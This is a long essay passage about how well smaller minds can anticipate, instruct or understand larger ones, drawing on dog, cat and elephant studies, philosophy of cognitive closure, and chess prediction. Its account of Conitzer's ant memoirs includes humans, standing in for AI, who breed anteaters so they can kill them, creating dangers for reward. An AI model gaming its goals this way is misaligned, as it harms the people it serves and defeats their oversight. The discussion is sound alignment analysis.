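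A later study, *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023), limited the cues dogs could get from the experimenter. She stayed silent, kept a neutral expression and wore a face mask. She offered sausage through a hole in a panel, which kept the dogs from reaching her or any food she dropped. The dogs would wait at the panel if they still expected food and wander off if they had given up. They spent more time away when she teased them with the sausage than when she clumsily dropped it. A second group of 48 dogs behaved the same way as the first 48, and computer tracking of the first group on video showed the same pattern.

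The dogs do seem to notice the difference, but two further results make it doubtful that they were judging the person. When a cover blocked the holes, the experimenter was just as willing to give food as when she was clumsy, yet the dogs spent even more time away than when she teased them, perhaps because they could see that no food would get through. Some went round to the side, where there was only wire mesh. This suggests that waiting at the panel depended more on the chance of getting food there than on any opinion of the experimenter.

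In the second experiment, one woman did all the teasing and another was always clumsy. The dogs could then approach either of them, and 47 per cent went to the clumsy one first. When the two women pointed at different bowls, the dogs chose the clumsy one's bowl 46 per cent of the time. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. The dogs had received equal amounts of food from both women, so they may have had little reason to prefer one. Still, there is no sign that they learned anything about either woman that they could use in a new situation.

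### Where a cat thinks its owner is

*Socio-spatial cognition in cats* (Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on whether cats keep track of an owner they cannot see. It tested 50 cats, 27 of them in cat cafés, where the main caregiver counted as the owner. A loudspeaker outside the room played the owner's voice calling the cat's name five times. Two and a half seconds later, the voice called again, sometimes from a second loudspeaker inside the room and at least four metres away, too far for anyone to have moved in that time. In other trials, the last call was in a stranger's voice.

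Eight people then watched the videos, with a plain tone in place of the last call, and rated the cat's surprise from 0 to 4. They gave the highest ratings when the owner's voice had seemed to jump from one place to another. The cats seemed to have an idea of where their owner was and to be surprised when it was wrong.

Other results from the study are less clear. How quickly the cats turned towards the second loudspeaker did not depend on whose voice it played. The effect also disappeared when the researchers used the meows of familiar cats, which is unexpected because a cat can't be in two places at once either. Since the first five calls always came from the owner, the experiment can't show whether cats track their owners in particular or anyone who calls them.

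### Why counting neurons does not count concepts

Wolfram begins his cat comparison by estimating that a cat has about 100 million neurons and a human perhaps 100 billion, a thousandfold difference. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have measured the numbers by dissolving brain tissue, staining the cell nuclei and counting those that belong to neurons. The animal figures below come from *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017) and *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), which also gives the human averages.

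| | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 billion | 250 million |
| Dog | 2.25 billion | 528 million |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion | 251 million |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |

The cat, bear and elephant figures each come from one animal, and the dog figures from two. Even so, the cat has about twelve times as many neurons as Wolfram says, and a human has about 70 times as many as a cat, not a thousand. The error barely affects his argument, because he uses the figures only to say that human language is possible with a brain like ours and apparently not with a cat's.

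The table is a bigger problem for using the total number of neurons as a measure of concepts. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that these extra neurons may process signals from the trunk or very low-pitched calls. A bear has eight times as many neurons as a cat but about as many in the cortex.

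Humans rank first if we count only the neurons in the cortex, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think this number may help explain human abilities. They had earlier proposed the combined total for the cortex and cerebellum, which would put the elephant far ahead of us. The cortical count is probably the better guide, but it was chosen partly because of data from one elephant, so it needs testing on other large brains.

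Even a perfect count of the neurons in a cortex would not show how many concepts its owner had. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages for the human cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons, and each found that individuals could differ by 100 per cent or more. It would be strange to conclude that some people have twice as many concepts as others. Comparing humans with great apes raises the same difficulty, since Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* (2026) notes that humans do not have orders of magnitude more neurons than great apes.

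Experience also makes a difference, which neuron counts would not show. In *Cats learn the names of their friend cats in their daily lives*, house cats looked longer at a screen when they heard the name of one cat they lived with and then saw the face of another, but cats from cafés did not. *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling* describes a similar contrast between two elephant populations. Elephants in Amboseli reacted most defensively to recorded calls that simulated older elephants, but those in Pilanesberg, a population founded by young elephants orphaned in culls elsewhere, showed no such difference. The Amboseli elephants had grown up with elders to learn from, but did not necessarily have more neurons.

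### The trip to the vet

A cat due for a vaccination sees its owner take the carrier out of the cupboard and hides under the bed. It has correctly predicted that it will soon be somewhere unpleasant. It may also predict some of what she does next, such as rattling a box of treats to lure it out. But it can't explain why she is taking it to the vet, because that would require understanding infection, immunity and the risk of falling ill next year. It also can't check whether the vet has chosen the right vaccine.

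The cat will probably also misread the purpose of the visit. As far as it can tell, its owner hands it to a stranger who hurts it. Further visits won't correct this impression, because the cat can't notice that the vaccine kept it from getting ill.

A cat also cannot foresee a new kind of act. Suppose its owner decides to have a microchip put under its skin in case it gets lost. A friend who had never heard of microchips, but knew that the owner worried about losing the cat, might guess that she would want some way of identifying it. The cat has only its record of past visits to the vet, which is useful only for predicting the kinds of things that happened on those visits.

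### What could ants ask of people?

The animals discussed so far have only had to anticipate people. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, imagines ants that could also direct them. He wants to know how people could instruct an AI far more intelligent than they are. He can't give examples of options that no human could think of, so he gives humans the role of the AI and ants the role of humans. He assumes that the humans will obey, and asks what the ants could usefully tell them to do. The humans succeed if they do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, rather than what people might think is best for them.

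He tells the story through seven imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, the humans do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They do these jobs well but never study the world, so they are helpless when a disease destroys the colonies.

In the second memoir, the humans are free to act as they like and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside ant colonies to spear them, but some of the anteaters eat many ants before they are killed. Conitzer's ants could not have predicted the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards. Stories about AI that pursues the wrong goal, by contrast, often end in disasters that readers could have predicted.

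The next three memoirs put limits on humans who have learned about disease. In the first, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time but must act much as before, so they identify the fungus killing the ants and do nothing about it. In the second, they may only give the ants information. They tell the ants where food and predators are but fail to explain what an infection is. In the third, they may use their knowledge only in acts the ants could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal. Limits like these might prevent humans from setting up anteater farms, but they also prevent them from treating the ants with medicine.

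In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything that leaves certain sacred things, such as the ant hill, unchanged. They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who stay on Earth and don't know what a planet is. The ants might have liked to settle other planets in slightly different hills, but the rule forbids it. In the seventh, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. It decides that some of them would probably like to travel near the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagree about this, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be the same ants.

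Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory arrangement. He concludes that many current approaches to alignment, the attempt to make AI act as people want, seem inadequate for an AI that is to us as we are to ants, though they may still be valuable for less extreme systems. He thinks the larger problem involves some of the hardest questions in philosophy, including whether there are facts about right and wrong that a superior mind could discover for itself, but he does not call it hopeless.

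The memoirs show convincingly that an instruction can make sense in the smaller mind's terms and still suit the larger mind's options badly. "Lead sick ants away" is good advice for anyone without an antifungal. But Conitzer admits that his seven cases may leave something out. One possible omission is a trial, in which the humans treat a single colony with the antifungal and let the ants see whether it survives. The ants would not need to understand the medicine to benefit from this. A trial would help only with results they could observe, though, so they would still miss any harm that did not affect the colony's survival.

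### How far people differ from ants

Conitzer warns that readers of his comparison may misjudge the galaxy full of servants because the servants are human, when they are meant to stand for AI. He also grants that real ants could never bring humans into their service, and that ants and humans both evolved, while people would build an AI. He thinks the last two points don't matter for his purposes because he is asking only what successful alignment would look like, not how it could come about. This is a fair answer to objections about where the larger mind came from, but it doesn't address the objection that people can do things with an instruction that ants can't.

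People have language and theories, and they know they may be missing something. An ant cannot say "protect us from whatever is killing us, even if we have never heard of it". A person can say this to a doctor and add that she wants to hear about any serious risk first. She can also forbid a whole class of acts without listing them. "Don't create dangers to be rewarded for removing them" would rule out anteater farms, even if nobody had thought of anteaters.

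Language also lets people pass on reasons. McComb suspects that when one elephant has a bad encounter with people, the rest of the family learns to fear them too. But no elephant can tell the others that the herders now receive compensation. A person who explains why something is dangerous helps listeners work out when the danger has passed.

Conitzer considers a version of this reply in which language and culture, perhaps with help from AI, let human understanding keep growing. With enough effort and help, people could then still contribute usefully to a much more intelligent system's decisions. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already near the highest possible level. But it assumes that nothing important lies permanently beyond what people can learn, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that. He mentions quantum physics as possible evidence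 against that assumption, because people still struggle to understand it intuitively a century after it was developed.

Quantum physics is a weak example for his purpose. Physicists grasp its concepts in the sense used here, because they can use them to solve new problems even if they can't picture what the equations describe. Ants have no comparable grasp of infectious disease. If a larger mind's ideas were like quantum physics, people might find them deeply strange and still be able to work with them.

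The reply does show that the literal comparison with ants or cats fails, but people can know that they are missing something without knowing what it is. A traveller may know that there are tropical diseases she has never heard of. She can pack a first-aid kit, find out where the nearest hospital is and ask a doctor for advice, which is more than a cat could do, but she still won't recognise the first symptom of one of those diseases.

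## Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds and whether some concepts are closed to us

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They have a language and know a good deal about the world, but they could never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or Gödel's theorem about the limits of mathematical proof. Nagel thinks some things are probably beyond ordinary adults in the same way, and he shows step by step that this is at least possible.

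1. If such people lived among us, we could truly say that there are things about the world they cannot conceive.
2. Suppose the rest of us had never existed. Electricity would work as before, and the nine-year-olds would be no better at understanding it. What we would have said about them would still be true.
3. Now suppose there are beings who stand to us as we stand to the nine-year-olds. They could truly say the same about us.
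4. Take those beings away, and what they would have said about us is still true.

This shows that the idea of something beyond our understanding makes sense, whether or not a larger mind exists. It doesn't show that there is any such thing. Nagel then imagines one of the nine-year-olds taking up philosophy and suspecting that there are truths he and everyone like him could never grasp. The child can't give an example, but he is right, and Nagel sees no reason why the same thought should be nonsense when an adult has it.

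The suspicion is of little practical use to the young philosopher, because he can't predict, explain or check anything with it. If there were adults to watch, he could learn that an engineer's radios nearly always work, which is *predicting results*, and check a particular radio by switching it on.

Nagel directs the story against a view that *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states roughly as follows: necessarily, if something exists, there could be someone who counts as one of us and conceives that it exists. Nagel calls this idealism because it makes what exists depend on what minds like ours can think. How strong the view is depends on who counts as "us", since it would be almost empty if every possible mind did, however large. As T. R. Edward points out, Nagel never defines the word, but he clearly leaves out the permanent nine-year-olds.

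### Davidson's untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson was one of the philosophers Nagel had in mind. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson attacked the popular idea that different peoples or periods see the world through entirely different sets of concepts, or conceptual schemes. He identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so two schemes differ only where translation fails.

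Suppose visitors arrive from another planet and nobody can translate the noises they make. Davidson asks what could make those noises a language. One answer is that they organise the world, and organising means arranging several things, as someone organising a closet arranges the shirts and shoes in it. If the visitors' language arranges the same things as ours, translators have somewhere to start.

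The other answer is that the visitors' language fits the facts, which for Davidson means only that most of its sentences are true. He then relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's account of truth, in which a theory of truth for German has to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that statement translates the German sentence, so Davidson concludes that we have no idea what "true" would mean for a language we could not translate. *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) sets out this part of the argument in numbered premises and concludes that a complete failure of translation makes no sense.

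Davidson also rejects partial failure of translation. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. To decide, a listener has to assume that the friend is right about most things and see which reading fits better. Davidson thinks this method leaves no clear line between having different concepts and having different beliefs, so we can never say definitely that someone has a different conceptual scheme.

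Davidson's argument about total failure is best read as a point about evidence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. That seems right for the visitors. If we could interpret nothing they did, we would have no more reason to credit them with thoughts than to credit the weather with them. But it doesn't follow that they have none, and Nagel rejects this step from what people could recognise to what could exist. Total closure is therefore hard to state and perhaps impossible to detect, but Davidson has not shown that it cannot occur.

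The argument about partial failure is less effective against Nagel. We can translate all of the nine-year-olds' language into ours, but they can translate only part of ours into theirs. Davidson obscures this difference by speaking of languages that translate into one another. His method would help the children interpret an engineer's remarks about boats or lunch. It would also give them good reason to think that her other remarks mean something, since she makes them to her colleagues and afterwards the radio works. But it would not give them sentences of their own that mean the same as Maxwell's equations. They could borrow her words, as the girl with the tax form borrowed "deductible expense", and still be unable to use them in a new case.

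### Cognitive closure

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, called this kind of partial limit *cognitive closure*. By his definition, a type of mind M is cognitively closed with respect to a property P, or a theory T, if and only if M's ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of P or an understanding of T. The same type of mind can therefore be closed to one property or theory and open to another.

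A concept is closed to us only if the obstacle lies in our own minds and holds in principle, so ignorance that more time or money could fix does not count. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, note that nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but that obstacle is distance, which would stop any observer.

McGinn supports the idea by pointing out that a monkey's mind may grasp things a rat's can't, and ours may grasp things a monkey's can't. He says minds are biological products that vary, as bodies do. It would be surprising if ours could understand everything. Electrons exist even though monkeys can't conceive of them, so a property we can't conceive of could be just as real.

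A mind that cannot form a concept may still notice that something is missing. McGinn describes a mind of the kind the philosopher David Hume thought we have, in which every idea copies something supplied by the senses. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom. It could watch a puddle dry up and wonder where the water went, but never find the explanation. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He believes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that we could no more grasp this property than five-year-olds could understand relativity.

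Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky reached similar conclusions by looking at the mind rather than a particular problem. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) reconstructs Fodor's argument in four steps.

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A built-in structure limits what a mind can think.
3. A mind with such limits must be unable to think some important truths.
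4. Human minds are therefore unable to think some important truths.

Fodor also believed that all our basic concepts, even "proton", are innate, and that we can form others only by combining them. He saw no guarantee that these concepts include the ones a true science would need.

Chomsky argues from what he calls our science-forming faculty, meaning whatever parts of the mind people use in scientific inquiry. He compares it to the inborn ability that, on his theory of language, lets children learn some possible grammars easily and others not at all. He calls questions within the faculty's reach "problems" and those beyond it "mysteries". How parents pass on traits to their children was a problem even before anyone discovered the structure of DNA, because people could solve it and eventually did. Chomsky does not think anyone can draw a sharp line between the two kinds of question in advance.

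Vlerick rejects the third step of Fodor's argument because, he argues, a mind that cannot represent something in one way may be able to represent it in another. He imagines one creature that locates a point in space by two coordinates, and another that names a square on a grid, then a smaller square inside it, and so on. Neither may be able to use the other's method, but both can locate the same point with the same precision.

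Vlerick is right that limits on how we think don't by themselves imply limits on what we can think about. But his example compares two equally powerful ways of representing positions, one of which is a grid. A creature that could say only "left" or "right" would also have a way of representing positions, and it would miss nearly everything. Nobody knows whether human ways of thinking are more like the grid or like "left" and "right". Vlerick accepts that some concepts may be closed to us.

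### Does language break the comparison with animals?

Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel have each objected that people can understand questions that rats and monkeys can't. A monkey can't understand electrons or even questions about them, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. Kriegel holds that anyone who understands a question also understands its possible answers, so if we can formulate a problem, we can also formulate its solution.

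Dennett makes the point with the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. One volume must be the best account of consciousness that anyone could give in under 500 pages of short English sentences. Dennett asks why we couldn't understand the book, since we can understand each sentence in it.

Neither argument is convincing as it stands. The best short book on a subject may still be a poor one, and a reader can follow every sentence of a book without seeing how the sentences fit together. Mathematicians face this difficulty with proofs too long for anyone to follow. The problem for Kriegel's argument is that a permanent nine-year-old can ask what makes the radio work and be unable to understand the answer. Kriegel might reply that the child doesn't fully understand the question. But then we may not fully understand our questions about consciousness either,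 which would put us in the same position as the child.

Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, defends McGinn by separating two kinds of closure. In the linguistic kind, an animal is closed to a property because it cannot understand questions about it. Language might well free people from this kind. In the non-linguistic kind, the animal is closed to the property whether or not it understands such questions. For example, an animal that sees no colours would still not know what red looks like if it learned to talk. Dennett's and Kriegel's objection does not apply to the second kind, so animals still give us some reason to think that people could be closed in this way.

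Demircioglu likens the comparison to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some ways, such as having moons. He claims only that such similarities make a hypothesis worth considering, not that they establish it. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that people can understand questions about any property, since they can simply ask, for example, "What is the property that physicists call space-time?" This concession weakens Kriegel's position, because if questions are so easy to understand, being able to ask one is very little evidence that we could understand the answer.

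### Knowing a mind by resembling it

One kind of limit would apply especially to knowledge of other minds. In *Limits of Intelligence*, McGinn takes from his reading of Nagel the argument that we can grasp other minds only by being mentally similar to them. We can know what an elephant is without having a trunk, but we can never learn what it is like to find one's way by echoes, as a bat does, just by thinking hard. We would need to have the bat's experiences ourselves. The limit works in both directions, and McGinn suggests that greatly superior beings might have trouble understanding our minds too.

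If he is right, some concepts of a larger mind's experiences would be closed to anyone who had never had similar experiences. This would rule out *grasping a concept* of that kind but leave the other standards largely unaffected. McGinn allows that we can learn all about a bat's brain, and a zoologist can predict where a bat will hunt without knowing how its echoes feel. But she cannot use the method Hayek described, predicting others from what she knows of her own mind, because it works only between similar minds.

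In the same essay, McGinn doubts that minds vastly larger than ours could exist. His example is the Organians in *Star Trek*, who according to Mr Spock are to humans as humans are to amoebas. McGinn replies that there is only so much to know. He says that nobody could be enormously better than we are at checkers, and that reality is like checkers because "once you know the rules there is nowhere else to go". He guesses that people are already about nine tenths of the way to the limit.

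This confuses knowing the rules of a game with playing it well. McGinn doubts that the Organians would be much better than us at chess, among other subjects. A child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but computer programs already play far better than any human champion. Even if people one day knew all the basic laws of nature, a larger mind could still be much better at working out what follows from them.

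### What people can write down but not picture

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry think McGinn's case rests on two meanings of "understand". They call it representational closure when people cannot form a true theory of something, and psychological closure when people may have a true theory but never grasp it intuitively. McGinn wants to establish that people cannot form the true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry argue that his evidence is mostly that the subject bewilders us, which bears only on psychological closure.

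The feeling of understanding a theory is a poor guide to whether it is true. Astronomers once had an excellent grasp of Ptolemy's theory that the sun goes round the Earth, even though it was false.

A later paper, *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), uses the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, to show how people can represent something they can't picture. Anyone can work out how many corners and edges a tesseract has. Sliding a square in a new direction makes a cube. The square's four corners become eight, because there is one set where the square started and another where it stopped. Its four edges also double to eight, and each of the four moving corners traces a new edge, which makes twelve. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The cube's eight corners become sixteen. Its twelve edges double to 24, and the eight moving corners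 add eight more, which makes 32.

Quantum mechanics is their main example. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by either of two routes. The theory gives each route a number called an amplitude, and physicists find the chance of the particle's arrival by adding the amplitudes of the open routes and squaring the size of the total. Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, but ordinary ones are enough here. If one route has amplitude ½ and the other −½, the chance of arrival with only one route open is (½)² = ¼. Opening the other route as well reduces the chance to (½ − ½)² = 0, so the particle never arrives.

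No everyday object behaves like this, and physicists still disagree about how to picture what is happening. But they can calculate what the detector will record, and experiments match their predictions extremely closely. So they can grasp the concept of an amplitude without being able to picture one. This makes psychological closure less of an obstacle to describing a larger mind than it sounds.

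A lack of intuition for a subject may not be permanent. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, but Boudry and colleagues report that experts often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why. Comparisons help them develop this intuition. For example, they can understand a good deal about how particles scatter from what they already know about water waves. Boudry and colleagues conclude that the limits of understanding are more like a swamp than a wall, because progress gets slower and more expensive but has no definite point where it must stop.

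They also object that McGinn and Chomsky judge what people can know by a single unaided brain. McGinn once compared the limits of our minds to our inability to fly, and Vlerick replies that people fly in aeroplanes. Writing likewise extends memory, mathematics lets people reason about things they can't picture, and instruments detect what the senses miss. Scientists also divide the work, so a profession can understand a discovery that none of its members understands in full.

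Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that humans, whose brains had evolved to deal with slow objects of moderate size, could never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although human brains have not changed significantly since. The story is a good warning against declaring a subject closed too early. But it relies on hindsight, so it can include only subjects that people did come to understand, and not any that may really be closed to us.

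A second difficulty is that tools help only a mind that can use them. Nagel's nine-year-olds could have pencils, libraries and each other's company and still never understand Maxwell's equations. The writers want anyone who thinks some concepts are closed to us to prove that no combination of tools would help, which nobody could do, but they haven't shown that some combination always will. They suggest that other animals may be limited as an adding machine is, while people are more like a computer that can run any program. If that comparison were exact, it would prove them right.

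### Could a person learn anything at all?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to create and understand any explanation there is. He accepts that a larger mind could have more memory or work faster, but says people can make up for both with machines. He thinks that believing in things no human could ever understand is no better than believing in the supernatural.

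People who discuss AI on internet forums often give a simpler argument based on Turing completeness. They argue that if a larger mind's thinking is a computation, a person with enough time could carry it out by hand, and so could think anything the larger mind can.

Being able to carry out every step of a larger mind's thought doesn't mean we could understand it. Suppose that one such thought takes 30 trillion simple steps. A clerk who did one step every second, without sleeping, would finish after about 950,000 years. She would then know for certain what result the mind would reach, but she would have seen only symbols and rules, and she might have no idea what the thought was about. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word of the language.

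If an ant's nervous system is Turing complete too, as it may be, the forum argument also implies the absurd result that ants can understand whatever we can. Its defenders answer that people can learn to use their brains as general-purpose computers, but nobody can teach an ant to do this. That is sensible, but it makes teachability the important property, and nobody has proved that a mind that can learn some mathematics can learn all of it.

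Deutsch's version is less open to this objection because it concerns explanations rather than following instructions. He would agree that the clerk has understood nothing yet, and would expect her to look for a shorter account of what the symbols mean. But there may be no such account, or it may still be too long for her to hold in her head. Computer scientists have defined a universal computer exactly and proved that particular machines meet the definition. Nobody has a comparable definition of a universal explainer, so the claim that people are universal explainers remains a conjecture, supported mainly by the success of science so far.

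Even if Deutsch is right in principle, people could be unable to keep up with a larger mind. If that mind took an hour to reach an idea that people needed a thousand years to understand, it would be ahead of them for nearly all that time. The idea would not be a mystery in Chomsky's sense, but people would understand it too late to predict what the mind was about to do.

### What mathematics might leave out

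All these replies assume that human mathematics, with enough work, can express whatever matters. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, presents his doubts about this as a list of questions in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He asks whether people can ever create wholly new kinds of cognitive ability or can only enlarge the few they were born with. He also asks whether our science and mathematics have a severely restricted form, and whether this is an accident of our history.

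Wolpert answers yes to the question about form. All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite set. "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols, and a proof is a finite series of such strings. Ordinary language has the same structure, which Wolpert finds suspicious, since people may do mathematics this way only because that is how they talk.

The restriction to finite strings does leave something out. We can list all the finite strings of any language in numbered order, shortest first. Georg Cantor proved that no such list could include all the real numbers, the numbers that mark the points on a line. Most real numbers therefore have no name in any given language. But a short string can describe an infinite collection, as "all the real numbers" does, so people can still prove a lot about numbers they cannot name. It is unclear whether finite strings leave out anything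 that would help explain the world. A larger mind running on a digital computer would also work with finite strings, so it might be no better off.

Another of Wolpert's arguments concerns universality. No ordinary computer can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A computer with an added "oracle", a device that always answers this question correctly, could solve problems that no ordinary computer can, but it could not answer some new questions about oracle-equipped machines. Answering those would take a stronger oracle, and so on without end. If a larger mind worked like one of these machines, the clerk could not reproduce its thinking even in unlimited time. Nobody has found a physical process that acts as such an oracle, so the possibility is mathematical for now.

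Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. We know of billions of species that could not understand everything about physical reality, and only our own case is uncertain. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all of n cases have had some feature, the chance that the next one has it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With n in the billions, people almost certainly can't understand everything either. But the same reasoning would show that people almost certainly can't do algebra, since no other species can. The rule works only if we have no reason to think that the next case is different, and people already differ from other species in the relevant way.

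### Are there several general ways of thinking?

Two minds could both be able to learn anything and still find each other very hard to understand. In *Are there cognitive realms?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2022) asks whether there are fundamentally different ways of thinking that each have no limit on what they can come to understand. He calls these "cognitive realms". If they exist, a person's long experience with other people could mislead her when she tries to interpret a mind with a different origin. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence raises a similar worry, but it concerns uneven abilities, whereas two minds in different realms might be equally able at everything.

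He stresses that he has no clear examples. The nearest is perhaps natural selection, which has designed eyes and wings just by changing how common different gene variants are. It seems to have nothing like beliefs that anyone could state in sentences.

One reason to expect realms is that the parts of a mind have to suit each other. Benson-Tilsen compares this with a team of programmers who agree that no piece of code may alter the data it receives. Code that does might work well elsewhere, but it breaks things in their program. Small early differences between minds could grow because each new part has to fit the parts already there. Mixing two such minds might not combine their strengths, just as mixing halves of two good decks in a collectible card game usually makes a bad deck.

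We also have reason to expect minds to be alike, since they all face the same limits on what they can infer from their evidence and how much they can compute. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that minds may represent something more similarly as they understand it better. If so, a larger mind might have a concept of a prime number quite close to ours, though it would probably know much more about primes.

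Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, answered him in a comment by treating minds as learning algorithms. In her terms, an algorithm's "semantics" covers what it is trying to learn, what data it receives and what counts as success. Its "syntax" is the range of hypotheses it can consider and the initial probability it assigns to each. She thinks minds with different semantics may not form separate realms, because many of them might change into the same type once they reflected on themselves.

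She asks whether there is a universal syntax, one into which we could efficiently translate any other syntax that lets a mind learn efficiently. She considers this question wide open. It improves on the argument from Turing completeness because the efficiency requirement rules out the clerk and her 950,000 years. If a universal syntax exists and human brains have it, any larger mind's hypotheses would have a reasonably short human version. If none exists, some minds could quickly learn things that we could only describe at unusable length.

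Kosoy adds that any learning algorithm people devise plausibly has a syntax no stronger than their own, because discovering it suggests a way of fitting it into human thought. This may not follow, because an engineer can write a learning algorithm on one page and still be unable to think the way it does at any useful speed.

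## A stronger chess player: the result is predictable, the moves are not

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote one of his first stories, "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have amplified. He never wrote what he considered the important story, a sequel about the first amplified human. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to see this as a general problem. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, extrapolation fails and the world passes beyond human understanding.

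*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a 1993 essay in which Vinge says that writers of technically careful science fiction felt this difficulty first, as "an opaque wall across the future". A story needs particulars, so the novelist has to decide what the amplified woman says at dinner, and an ordinary woman could have said anything the novelist can think of. But Campbell could have predicted, without writing any of her dialogue, that she would win the argument. Vinge's claim covers predicting both acts and results, but an observer may be able to predict results even when she can't predict acts.

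### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were nowhere near that good at chess, so they can't have known its moves in advance. They still knew that it would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the surer they could be that it would succeed.

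Yudkowsky uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital (a website Yudkowsky helped to found), states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one when the task is too complicated for perfect play.

The programmers could also explain how the program chose its moves, because they had written the procedure. It looked many moves ahead, scored the positions it reached and picked the move with the best prospects against good replies. Designers who build something more capable than themselves have little to rely on beyond this kind of explanation. As Arbital points out, they have to approve the design without knowing exactly what it will do.

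The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is used to predict chess results from players' ratings, which rise with good results and fall with bad ones. If one player's rating is d points above another's, her expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−½) is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76.

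| Rating gap | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score | Points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 76 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |

Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the favourite's odds by ten, so a 400-point gap gives odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point gap gives 100 to 1. A club player rated 1,600 who plays a master rated 2,400 should therefore expect about one point from a hundred games. The formula doesn't refer to pieces, openings or plans, so she could calculate this without knowing the rules of chess. It also predicts only the total score, not the numbers of wins, draws and losses. A score of 76 from a hundred games could come from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, or from 76 wins and 24 losses.

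People can predict chess moves to some extent, with help. In *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes a model that uses a player's rating and a computer's evaluation of the available moves to estimate how likely the player is to choose each one. His main principle is that choosing the computer's preferred move means much less when that move clearly stands out, such as recapturing a queen, than when many moves are nearly equal. But the model relies on evaluations from a computer that plays chess very well. If a club player uses only her own judgement, her correct predictions will mostly be of obvious moves.

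### Two players with the same forecast

Yudkowsky imagined a spectator who, before each of Deep Blue's moves, writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. If there are twenty and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each one 5 per cent. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random with the probabilities she wrote down. Her beliefs about the two players' next moves are exactly the same, yet she expects Deep Blue to beat a strong human player and RandomBlue to lose.

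Suppose her forecasts are quite good, and on each turn she gives only a tenth of her probability to moves that lose the game. She doesn't know which moves those are. RandomBlue will play one about every tenth turn, so its chance of avoiding them for forty turns is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. Deep Blue can usually identify these moves and avoid them.

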